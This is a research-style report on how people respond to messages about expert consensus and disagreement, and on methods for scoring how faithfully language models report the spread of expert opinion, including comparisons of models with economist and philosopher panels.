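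These experiments are better at testing whether a message changes people's estimates of expert agreement than at testing later steps, such as whether higher estimates change beliefs. Researchers can randomly choose who sees the message, but not whose estimate rises or whose beliefs change. If the people whose estimates rose most also became more worried, something else about them, such as trust in scientists, might explain both. Comparing everyone who saw the message with everyone who didn't, on each outcome separately, gives more convincing evidence.

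*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 meta-analysis led by the communication scientist Aart van Stekelenburg, pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived agreement by 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but only two experiments dealt with vaccination, too few to draw a conclusion. The 0.55 is probably a little high, since leaving out a few extreme or questionable experiments reduced it to about 0.45, and the eight preregistered experiments averaged 0.36. The effect on belief varied much less across experiments.

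*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest single test so far, with 10,527 people recruited online on six continents. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, another read a longer version of the same message, and a control group read neither. The table compares the first group with the control group.

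| Outcome | Effect size | 95% interval | Share of control group below the average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51% |

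The effect shrinks at each step away from the message. The first effect is so much larger partly because the question is so close to the message. Somebody who has just read "97%" and is then asked how many scientists agree could be repeating the number without having changed their mind. Većkalov and colleagues cite studies that still detected the effect days and weeks later, so people aren't only repeating what they just read, but the figure for belief is a better measure of what they took from the message.

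The gateway model could still be right even though this experiment detected no effect on support for action. Roughly a sixth of the effect on perceived agreement carried over to belief. If a sixth of the effect on belief then carried over to support for action, that last effect would be about 0.01, too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Even if the model is right, then, one message would hardly change anyone's views on policy.

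The samples limit how far the results apply. Sixty-eight percent of participants had a university degree, 82% lived in towns or cities, and the number of participants per country ranged from nine in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. Before reading anything, participants estimated scientific agreement at about 85% on average, only 12 points too low, which left little to correct. Less educated participants might have changed their estimates more.

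People hostile to climate science showed no sign of reacting against the message. Participants with right-leaning views or little trust in climate scientists changed their estimates slightly more than others, apparently because they began with lower ones. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. It found that the messages may irritate some conservatives, but there was no evidence across the experiments that they backfire.

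The longer message in the 27-country experiment added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but it changed beliefs, worry and support for action no more than the shorter one did. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants already underestimated the 88% figure by only about four points, or because 88% leaves enough visible dissent to be unconvincing. If the second explanation is right, then on questions where experts are less united than they are on the cause of warming, accurately reporting that most experts agree might raise readers' estimates of agreement and do little else.

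Some readers may also not know why agreement among scientists should count as evidence. Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs But Not Climate Change* describes an experiment in which van Stekelenburg and his colleagues explained what "scientific consensus" means and then reported what most scientists think. This corrected beliefs about the safety of genetically modified food but was less effective on climate change, where people have probably heard more from both sides.

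### When people act on the report

The best evidence that reporting expert opinion can change what people do comes from the Czech Republic. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in 2021, and 90% trusted the Covid-19 vaccines. In a representative sample of 2,101 members of the public, 90% underestimated doctors' trust, and the most common guess was that only half of doctors trusted the vaccines. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the sample the true figure and tracked vaccinations for nine months. Vaccination was about four percentage points higher in the group that learned the figure, and the difference lasted.

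That is a far more useful result than a small change in an attitude scale, but the circumstances probably explain much of it. The typical Czech was wrong by about 40 points, compared with 12 in the climate experiment, so the figure was new information. The action was free, available and likely to benefit the person who took it, while supporting a climate policy brings almost no benefit to any one supporter. Most patients have also met doctors and trust them. A chatbot reporting nutrition researchers' views on breakfast would also be informing an easy choice that is likely to benefit the user, but the views might be less surprising and the researchers less familiar and trusted.

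The experiment also depended on having a survey to report. Before the survey, a journalist who interviewed one doctor for the vaccines and one against would have had no figure for how many doctors held each view.

### Repetition that looks like agreement

People can also come to believe that experts agree, without being told so, by repeatedly seeing the same claim. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) had people read several articles that reached the same conclusion, based on either different primary sources or a single one. Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even right after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable. The researchers called this the illusion of consensus.

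This is a serious mistake, because articles that only repeat one source add no evidence, and neither do experts who copy a colleague. The apparent agreement about beta amyloid in muscle disease, which rested on a handful of experiments, would have misled most of these readers.

Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) thought that people might trust one repeated source as much as genuine agreement among several because they can't tell whether the several sources are really independent. Two reports by different economists may use the same government data, for example. When the researchers made the independence of the sources clear, people trusted genuine agreement more than the repeated source, though they still gave repetition some credibility it did not deserve. A chatbot could therefore help by saying whether its sources rest on separate evidence, since readers apparently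 use that information when they have it.

Repetition also works on people who have reason to resist it. In the two experiments in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, researchers had people rate claims, some of which they had already seen once. Around 90% of the participants accepted human-caused climate change, yet a single repetition made claims favoured by climate sceptics seem more true to them. The effect doesn't depend on readers mistaking the repetition for a second source, so checking where claims come from would not remove it entirely. (How often a claim appears also affects what language models say, though by a different route.)

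### What honest disagreement costs

Nearly all the messages in these experiments reported overwhelming agreement. The meta-analysis of 43 experiments included messages that stated a percentage only if the percentage was at least 82%. A chatbot answering questions about diet or the minimum wage will often have to report much less agreement, and developers might worry that users would then stop trusting the experts or the chatbot.

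Another meta-analysis, of 71 experiments with 62,895 participants, compared messages that mentioned scientific uncertainty with messages that did not. It distinguished disagreement among experts from gaps in scientific knowledge and from imprecise measurements, such as a range given in place of a single number. Reports of disagreement made people see the science as more uncertain (effect size 0.41), but did not reliably reduce the credibility of the message or its source (−0.08, 95% interval −0.19 to 0.02). Admitting gaps slightly increased credibility (0.09).

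Reports of disagreement made attitudes towards the claim or proposal less favourable, with an effect of −0.12, while admitting gaps in knowledge had no reliable effect on them. If experts really are divided about whether a policy works, people who learn this should become a little less confident in it. The lost support is a harm only when experts largely agree, and then the fault lies in a misleading report, not in honesty about disagreement.

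Across all three kinds of uncertainty, credibility fell slightly for health topics (by 0.08) but not for technology or the environment. It also fell in countries where people tend to be uncomfortable with ambiguity, such as Japan and South Korea, though most of the evidence from those countries came from one study. Admitting disagreement about breakfast, a health topic, is therefore more likely to reduce trust in a chatbot than admitting disagreement about technology or the environment, but probably not by much.

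Individual experiments have produced less consistent results. Koehler describes one by Jensen and Hurley (2012), in which people read two news articles about a scientific controversy. When the articles disagreed, readers saw more uncertainty on one issue and less on another. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reports an experiment in which researchers told some people that 97% of scientists agreed about climate change or genetically modified food, and told others that only 63% did. Beliefs followed perceived agreement on both topics, which implies that a false report of division could do about as much harm as an accurate report of agreement does good.

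All of these experiments measure people's reactions soon after they read a message, so they can't show how people react when they learn, months later, that a confident "experts agree" was wrong. That situation matters most in deciding between a faithful report and a simpler one. The damage to trust when an overstatement is exposed might well be larger than −0.08.

### When a chatbot gives the report

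In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then rated the credibility of the claims and the answers. Participants' own characteristics were the strongest predictors of credibility. Younger people, people who already knew ChatGPT, and people who paid attention to climate change or accepted the scientific consensus found ChatGPT more credible. After controlling for these differences, answers with more cues of authority were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes to climate change.

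These are associations, so they don't establish what the chatbot's answers caused. A user who already accepts climate science may ask different questions and get answers that cite different sources. Still, the result suggests a problem that the consensus experiments largely avoided because their researchers chose what people read. If people who doubt the consensus also find the chatbot less credible, its reports of expert opinion will influence them less, even though they have the most to learn from those reports.

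A more informative experiment would take a question on which the spread of expert opinion has been recorded, such as one from the Clark Center's panel, and randomly assign people to hear that spread from a chatbot, a newspaper or the panel. Other groups could hear only that "experts agree", or only the chatbot's own verdict. Participants could then be asked how many experts hold each view, what they themselves believe, and what they would do. The results might differ from those of the printed-message experiments, partly because chatbot users can ask follow-up questions. Someone who reads that 93% of economists favour a carbon tax over fuel-economy rules may well ask what the others think. The chatbot would then give the kind of dissenting comment that made the percentages less clear to Koehler's readers, but at the user's request and perhaps at much greater length.

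## Scoring an AI answer against a recorded spread of opinion

An examiner can score a chatbot against a recorded survey of experts, like the one of Czech doctors. The examiner asks the chatbot a question from the survey, works out what share of experts the reply assigns to each view, explicitly or by implication, and calculates how far those shares are from the survey's.

The test needs questions that divide experts as well as ones they agree on. If every panel split about 95% for, 3% unsure and 2% against, a chatbot that always answered "experts agree" would be almost right every time. The test also needs questions of fact. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 language models with the Clark Center's panels, using polls from 2011 to January 2026. They removed only questions that weren't about economics or that had links or images, so the remaining 885 apparently include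 some that depend partly on values, such as whether a $9 minimum wage is a desirable policy.

How the examiner asks also matters. Gürdal and Torul told each model that it was an expert economist and had it answer on the panel's five-point scale, which produces a vote rather than a report of how other economists vote. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a spread of opinion from a model. In one, the model answers many times as a survey participant, and the researchers add up the answers. In the other, the model states the shares directly, which is closer to what a chatbot does when it reports expert opinion. But few users ask for percentages, and a chatbot that can give the split on request may not mention it otherwise, so the examiner should also ask the question as a user would.

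When a model chooses from a list of options, their order can distort its answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put US census questions to 43 models, all now several years old, and found that they favoured whichever option was labelled "A". Shuffling the options and averaging the results removes this bias.

### Two measures of distance

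The simplest measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

total variation distance = ½ × (|difference in accept| + |difference in unsure| + |difference in reject|)

In the invented breakfast panel of 100 researchers, 60 were for, 25 were unsure and 15 were against. If "experts are evenly split" means 50% for, nobody unsure and 50% against, its distance from the panel is ½ × (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.35) = 0.35, meaning 35 researchers would have to change their answers to make the reply true. If "experts agree" means 100% for, 40 would have to change, and the distance is 0.40.

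Total variation distance treats every change of answer alike, although a researcher who goes from "reject" to "accept" has moved further than one who goes from "unsure" to "accept". The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, counts the steps. To turn the panel into "experts agree", 25 researchers would move one step and 15 would move two, which makes 55 steps per 100 researchers, or 0.55. On three ordered options, the formula is:

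earth mover's distance = |difference in accept| + |difference in (accept + unsure)|

| Reply | Read as accept / unsure / reject | Total variation | Earth mover's | Matches the modal answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts are evenly split" | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | No |
| "Experts agree" | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Yes |
| "About 60 in 100 accept this, 25 are unsure and 15 reject it" | 60 / 25 / 15 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

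*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compares language models with opinion surveys using the earth mover's distance, because survey options usually have an order. To compare questions with scales of different lengths, researchers divide the distance by its largest possible value, as in *ChronoCulture* (2026). For three options that value is 2, so distances of 0.45 and 0.55 become about 0.23 and 0.28.

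Another advantage of the earth mover's distance here is that it stays at 0.45 if "evenly split" is read as a third of experts in each group, while the total variation distance falls from 0.35 to 0.27. But the earth mover's distance treats "unsure" as halfway between the other two answers, which suits a researcher who finds the evidence balanced better than one who hasn't read it.

A third common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, works badly for surveys because it becomes infinite if the reply gives zero probability to an option that some experts chose. Both flawed replies leave out the 25 unsure researchers, so both would score infinity and the measure could not rank them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) prefers total variation partly for this reason.

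On this panel, false balance scores slightly better than overstated consensus. The order would reverse if the panel had split 90, 5 and 5, because "experts agree" would then be 0.10 away by total variation and "evenly split" would be 0.45 away. Neither measure accounts for which mistake does more harm to the person asking.

### Why matching the modal answer is not enough

The usual shortcut is to count how often a model's answer matches the panel's most common answer. This is easy because the model only has to give one word, which needs no interpretation. But on the breakfast question, "experts agree" gets full marks, the same as an answer that accurately reports the spread of opinion. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a test while overstating the consensus on every question.

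Modal matching is also unstable on divided questions. In the Clark Center's poll on jobs and the $9 minimum wage, 34% agreed and 32% disagreed, so a model gets full marks for answering "agree" and none for answering "disagree" because of a two-point gap. Gürdal and Torul, whose main score is this kind of exact match, acknowledge in a footnote that if only 40% of the panel chose the leading answer, the score doesn't distinguish agreeing with the dominant view from being correct.

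They also report near matches, which are answers within one step of the modal answer on the five-point scale. A model that always answered "uncertain" would therefore get a near match on every question whose modal answer was "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree". The model with the most near matches ranked only seventh on exact matches.

### Reading "most experts" as a number

Measuring the distance between an AI answer and a recorded spread of opinion requires numbers, but many answers contain only words. Li, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*, had people replace percentages in 744 Wikipedia sentences with words from a fixed list. Percentages replaced with "most" averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 19 points, and those replaced with "some" averaged about 22%. The annotators often disagreed about which word to use.

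Suppose an examiner uses these averages to mark "most researchers accept it, though some disagree". The reply becomes 69% for, 22% against and the remaining 9% unsure, and both distances are 0.16. If the examiner instead assumes that "some" covers everyone who doesn't accept the claim, the reply becomes 69% for, 31% against and none unsure, and both distances are 0.25. Two reasonable rules therefore give the same sentence noticeably different marks. The exact value of "most" matters less. Under the second rule, any value from 60% to 85% gives 0.25, though the total variation distance rises to about 0.35 if "most" means 51% or 95%.

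Readers may also understand a phrase differently from its writer. In the first experiment in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, people who read that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change put the share at 62% on average, while people who saw a phone advertisement instead put it at 63%. Those who read "97.5%" said only 78%, so readers' estimates partly reflect what they believed beforehand. An examiner who marked replies by what readers took from them would penalise a reply that accurately stated 97.5%. It is better to take stated numbers at face value, and to give each vague phrase a range and report the best and worst scores that range allows.

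A reply can also imply a spread of opinion without mentioning experts. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues showed 414 UK participants headlines in which a climate scientist called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". In their other experiments, people took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 15% to 24%. But readers of "a small possibility" thought more climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the forecast than readers of "unlikely" did. The difference was large for a forecast about temperature and small for one about rainfall.

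Examiners with thousands of replies to score usually have another language model read them, and that model makes its own mistakes. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a model to sort free-text replies into survey options and compared its choices with an expert's. Agreement between the two was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that people use "many" for larger shares than "some", but that one of the models tested didn't reliably separate the two. Examiners should therefore check a sample of the readings by hand.

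### Missing votes and small panels

Some panel members give no opinion. Gürdal and Torul left out these responses, which were 17.9% of the total, and Grief-Albert and colleagues dropped refusals and rescaled the remaining shares to total 100%. Leaving out such responses and counting them are both defensible, but the examiner and the chatbot have to make the same choice. In the minimum wage poll, 10% of the panel gave no opinion or did not answer. A chatbot that correctly gives the shares among those who answered will have a total variation distance of 0.10 if the examiner marks it against the whole panel. A fair rule is to use the total stated in the reply, and to mark down replies that don't state one only when the difference is large.

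If a chatbot declines to answer, with a reply such as "I can't say what researchers think", there are no proportions to score. If the examiner leaves such replies out, a chatbot can improve its average by avoiding hard questions. The examiner should therefore report the share of questions answered next to the average distance.

A panel is also a small sample of a profession, and its margin of error carries over to the score. If 60%, 25% and 15% of all nutrition researchers held the three views, a chatbot that reported exactly those shares would still be about 0.05 away, on average, from a random panel of 100 and about 0.08 from a panel of 40. To see how much chance could have moved a score, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) redrew its human respondents at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the distance each time. The range of the middle 95% of those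 distances is the margin of error.

Another check is to compare one part of the panel with another. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the total variation distance between labels from a group of models and labels from people was 0.49, close to the 0.45 between two groups of the people themselves. Two random halves of the breakfast panel would differ by about 0.10 on average, so an examiner shouldn't read much into a gap of 0.05 between two chatbots on that one question.

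### Dissenters and their reasons

Suppose one chatbot tells the user that 60% of researchers accept the breakfast claim and 40% are unsure. Another says 45% accept it, 40% are unsure and 15% are against it. Both answers are 0.15 from the panel on both measures, but the first leaves out the researchers who are against the claim. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a discussion of how to compare models with varied human views, recommends reporting both a model's overall distance from those views and how it handles uncommon but credible answers. For expert panels, the examiner could list every view held by at least 5% of members and check whether the reply mentions each one.

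Distances also don't measure whether an answer gives the experts' reasons correctly. A chatbot could give the breakfast figures perfectly and then claim, without any basis, that the 15 opponents work for cereal companies. To catch this, the examiner needs a record of what the dissenters argued, such as the Clark Center panellists' comments. One panellist disagreed with the panel's statement on taxi fares, noting that some people would lose, but still thought that charging more at busy times was "probably a good policy". A reply that said he opposed the policy would misrepresent him, even if it got the percentages right.

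Research on summarising customer reviews offers a method. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), the marking scheme gives separate scores from zero to ten for how completely a summary covers the important opinions and how faithfully it represents each side's stance. The marker also looks for opinions that no review supports. Separate scores matter because a summary can mention every opinion and still misrepresent how common each one is. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) describes an earlier automatic measure that gave credit for matching any opinion in the reviews, whether frequent or rare. Marking schemes need more judgement than calculating a distance does, so two examiners are more likely to disagree about the result.

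### ConflictScore

No expert panel has answered most of the questions people ask chatbots, but a chatbot that searches the web retrieves documents that may disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the chatbot's reply acknowledges disagreement among those documents. A language model breaks the reply into single claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

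The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The count is the share of claims in conflict. The ratio is the number of documents that contradict a claim divided by the number that support or contradict it, averaged over all claims. Suppose a chatbot finds three articles supporting the breakfast claim and one contradicting it. If it replies "Skipping breakfast makes adults gain weight", the count is 1 and the ratio is 0.25. If it replies "Most of these articles link skipping breakfast to weight gain, but one found no link", both scores should be 0, because partial support counts as support.

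To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims from existing collections, some with conflicting documents and some without. With Gemini-3.5-Flash as the labeller, the method found 90% of the real conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real. Of 50 errors the researchers examined, 28 were mistakes in the test data's labels. They also told models about the conflicts in their first answers and had them answer again. This raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, by one to four percentage points in all four models.

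ConflictScore detects overstated consensus better than false balance. If 99 documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the reply "sources disagree about this" would probably score 0, since every document is consistent with that reply. The method also weights every document equally, so ten diet blogs count for more than one review of clinical trials. In one of the researchers' examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After receiving the conflict report, the model switched to the wrong answer because more documents supported it.

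A well-attributed answer can also lose marks. Liu and colleagues had three models write reports from conflicting documents on 100 contested topics. About half of the models' claims were in conflict, even when detailed instructions told the models to hedge and name their sources. The researchers suspect that these instructions produced sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y", in which each half commits to one side when the method scores it alone. A faithful report of expert opinion often has that form.

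### How an unhelpful answer can score well

A chatbot may get a low distance without knowing anything. One that always divided experts equally among the options would be 0.27 from the breakfast panel by total variation, closer than either "evenly split" or "experts agree". Grief-Albert and colleagues found that equal shares were also 0.27 away on average across 59 questions about economic opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that when they shuffled the options, models' answers moved towards equal shares, so the models seemed to best represent whichever groups of people were most evenly divided. Test results should therefore include the score for equal shares, so that readers can see how much better a chatbot did.

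The examiner's record may also be out of date. Suppose the nutrition researchers vote again after a large new trial, and now 30 accept the breakfast claim, 30 are unsure and 40 reject it. If the examiner still uses the old record, a chatbot that recites 60, 25 and 15 gets a perfect 0, while one that gives the new figures gets an earth mover's distance of 0.55, the same as one that answers "experts agree". Users who rely on the better-scoring chatbot will think that most researchers accept the claim, when the most common answer is now to reject it. Examiners can guard against this by asking about a named year as well as the present, as *ChronoCulture* did with prompts that gave a survey's year and matching prompts that left it out. If a chatbot gives identical figures for both, either opinion hasn't changed or the chatbot is repeating an old poll, and a newer poll can show which.

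Chatbots may also score well because the polls were in their training data. Gürdal and Torul compared models' errors on questions from just before and just after their training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose sharply at that point, which suggests it had relied partly on memory, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no detectable jump. A memorised poll is useful to someone who asks the same question while the results are current, but a good score based on memory is weak evidence of how well the chatbot will describe expert opinion on the many questions nobody has polled. Examiners can test this better by commissioning a new panel and keeping its answers private until the chatbot has replied.

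## Tests of language models against expert panels and scientific assessments

How well a language model compares with experts depends heavily on the task. Some researchers asked a model for its own answer to a question a panel had already answered. Others had the model play one expert after another and combined the answers, or showed it statements from a scientific assessment and had it guess the confidence rating scientists had given each. Very few have asked a model what share of experts hold each view, although that task is closest to reporting expert opinion faithfully.

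A model could do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. For example, it might accept the claim each time it plays one of the 100 researchers on the invented breakfast panel, but still state the panel's true split when asked.

### Asking the model for its own vote

Gürdal and Torul provide the most detailed evidence on models' own votes. They posed 885 of the Clark Center's questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Each model answered each question once, giving a one- or two-sentence reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

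The share of questions on which a model gave the panel's most common answer ranged from 45.2% for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Grok 4.1 scored nearly 14 points lower than the version before it.

A score of 65% is higher than that of the panel's own members, whose votes matched the panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time on average. Of the 15 models, 13 beat the members' average, which is easy to beat because it is the average share of economists who chose the most common answer. Somebody who knew the panel's views perfectly and always gave the most common answer would score 100%. The best models are closer to the centre of the profession than a typical panel member is, but well short of what a good reporter of the panel's views could achieve.

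The models also gave the five answers in different proportions from the economists, as the table shows. Gürdal and Torul's figures for the economists include the 17.9% of responses in which a panel member gave no opinion. The middle column leaves these out because the models always answered.

| Answer | Economists, all responses | Economists who gave an opinion | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
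| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | 0% |

Gürdal and Torul point out that the models answered "agree" nearly twice as often as the economists. Counting only economists who gave an opinion, the gap is 60% to 41%, mostly because the models rarely chose "strongly agree". When the two kinds of agreement are combined, the shares are nearly equal, at 60% for the models and 57% for the economists. The models differed more from the economists in how often they disagreed and in how often they answered "uncertain", which they did about half as often. Grok 4.1 answered "uncertain" only 0.7% of the time and disagreed, mildly or strongly, with about half of the statements.

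Even the near-absence of "strongly agree" from the models' answers is partly a result of the method. The economists' 16% counts individual answers, including some from economists who feel strongly about statements that most of their colleagues only mildly support. A model that always gave the panel's most common answer would say "strongly agree" only on questions where that was the most common answer, which is probably a smaller share. But four of the five models that Gürdal and Torul examined most closely never gave that answer in 885 questions, which is hard to explain unless something in their training discourages it.

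The researchers suspect that the models give moderate answers because of post-training, in which human raters may reward moderation. To look for stronger underlying views, they measured how closely each model's written reason resembled sample arguments for each of the five answers. "Strongly agree" received an average weight of 22% on this measure. But the measure is a poor guide to what a model means, because it matched the panel's most common answer only 29% to 38% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, wrote the sample arguments.

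The models also reported higher confidence than the economists, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8 for the panel. Grok 4.1 had one of the highest averages (8.4) and the lowest match rate. Gürdal and Torul call several of the models severely miscalibrated. Their test treats a confidence of 8 out of 10 as an 80% chance of matching the panel's most common answer, but the economists weren't rating their chance of matching the panel, and an economist can be sure that her colleagues are wrong. By this test the economists were worse calibrated than 13 of the 15 models, partly because the most confident panel members were often in the minority.

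It matters more to a user whether a model's confidence drops when experts are divided. When the economists' votes were more spread out by one step on the five-point scale, a large difference, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 2.5 points out of 10, while Grok 4.1's fell by only 0.7. A user who took Grok's "8 out of 10" as a sign that economists largely agreed would often be wrong.

### Why scores fall when experts disagree

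Gürdal and Torul's main conclusion is that models do badly on questions because they are contested, not because they are recent. Across questions from 2011 to 2025, the error of the models they tested, measured as the distance from the panel's modal answer, was slightly larger for later questions. This trend nearly disappeared once they accounted for how divided the economists were and how many were uncertain. They infer that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training text.

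That may be right, but this test would show larger errors on divided questions even if the models had a perfectly accurate picture of the economists' views. A few votes decide which answer is most common when two are nearly tied, as they were in the minimum wage poll, but not when 36 of 40 economists agree. A model's score on nearly tied questions therefore depends largely on luck.

The economists also agree with one another less often on contested questions. Two economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time on the third of questions with the least disagreement and 31.2% of the time on the third with the most, a relative drop of 33%. For pairs of models, agreement fell from 79.6% to 61.0%, a relative drop of 23%. These figures measure agreement within each group, not with the modal answer, but they show that the difficulty isn't unique to models.

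The statistical evidence is also weaker than the conclusion. The year of a question accounts for 0.4% of the variation in the models' errors across questions. Adding the economists' disagreement and uncertainty raises this to 8.8%, and adding the field of economics raises it to 12.3%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. There was also barely a trend to explain, since error rose by only 0.007 of a step per year on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.004.

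A user can learn little about what economists think from a model's vote on a divided question, since "agree" could stand for 90% of them or 38%. It is better to ask the model how economists split, which Gürdal and Torul didn't do.

Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing only questions on which experts largely agree. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of how models vote on policy proposals, uses five topics with a stable expert consensus: cutting carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. It rates votes as better the closer they are to the experts' position. This makes scoring easy, but a model could do well by always siding with what it took to be the establishment, without knowing how much experts agree on any topic.

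Consulting several models doesn't solve the problem either. Across all 885 questions, two models gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for two economists, and models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one. High agreement would be fine if the models were meant to report the panel's most common answer, since models that did this perfectly would always agree. But if a user treats the models as a panel, five matching answers will look like a consensus that the economists don't have.

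### Do models lean towards the market or the state?

A model could agree with economists in general and still favour one school among them. Economists in the United States sometimes distinguish a "freshwater" tradition, centred on Chicago and more supportive of markets, from a "saltwater" tradition at coastal universities, more supportive of government action. Gürdal and Torul compared how often each model matched economists from the two groups on the same question. They counted the University of Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater, and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater.

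The paper reports a freshwater bias in 13 of the 15 models, but the models also tended to match saltwater economists more often than they matched panel members from other institutions. The freshwater advantage was larger than the saltwater one in 10 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the clearest tilt, matching freshwater economists 3.8 points more often than members from other institutions and saltwater economists 1.9 points more often. GPT-5.2 showed no tilt, with figures of 1.8 and 1.9.

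Abstentions could produce differences of this size. The calculation uses all 45,983 responses, including those in which an economist gave no opinion. The models always gave one, so these responses seem to count as mismatches. If Chicago economists abstained five percentage points less often than other members, and a model matched 40% of the votes cast in both groups, it would still match the Chicago economists' responses two points more often.

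*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It uses published findings instead of votes, starting from *EconCausal* (2025), a collection of 10,490 cause-and-effect results from leading economics and finance journals. A model reads a description of the setting and predicts whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no clear effect or had a mixed effect.

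Lee and colleagues looked for published results on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers. Four language models classified the results, and two economics professors who checked a sample accepted at least 93% of the classifications. Of the contested results, 507 were what supporters of intervention would expect and 371 were what supporters of markets would expect. Lee and colleagues tested 20 models, which were right on 70.3% of the first group and 59.8% of the second. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate on the first group.

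A gap in accuracy does not necessarily indicate bias. Those percentages work out at about 150 mistakes in each group. If published results favour the intervention side 58 to 42, an unsure model does best by guessing that side, and it will then be right more often on the larger group. The models' guesses favoured the intervention side by about 60 to 40.

The direction of the mistakes is a better test of lean. Among closed models, mistakes towards the intervention side outnumbered mistakes towards the market side by 2.3% of all mistakes, or about six in 270. Among models that anyone can download, the figure was 7.3%. When the researchers matched cases for topic and difficulty, with 352 on each side, a 9.5-point gap in accuracy remained, so the lean is probably real, but it is much smaller than the headline gap suggests, at least for the closed models.

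Both findings can hold because the two studies measured different things. Gürdal and Torul measured whose votes a model's answers resembled, while Lee and colleagues measured the direction of its errors in guessing published results. A model might share Chicago economists' dislike of tariffs and also expect welfare programmes to work better than studies have found. The studies also differ in topics. Lee and colleagues found the largest gaps in health care (20 points) and welfare (15 points) and almost none in trade (1 point). International economics is the largest category in the Clark Center's questions, with 163 of 885, about twice as many as health, education and welfare.

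The studies' results agree where they tested the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the clearest freshwater tilt in the panel test, was also one of the few models that did better when the market side was right, though by only 0.9 points.

Gürdal and Torul also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the answers that three well-known economists might give. On the 346 questions where its imitations of John Cochrane, a market-oriented economist, and Daron Acemoglu of MIT clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models came closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. The imitations may exaggerate how far apart the two men are.

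These results give a reason to prefer a report of economists' disagreement to the model's own verdict, especially on health care and welfare. They don't show that a chatbot misreports what economists think, because a model could lean either way in its own votes and still describe the profession accurately.

### Having the model play the experts

A language model that can answer as one economist might also be able to answer as a whole panel, producing what researchers call a silicon sample. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested this with 277 philosophers whose survey answers were available online. They gave each model a philosopher's profile, including specialisms, university and year of doctorate, and had it answer up to 100 questions as that person, on a scale from "accept" to "reject".

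The simulated philosophers agreed with one another more than the real ones did. Variance per question averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models, which makes the models' standard deviations roughly 17% to 35% too small. The models also gave specialists in the same field similar views on questions where the surveys found no particular agreement among them.

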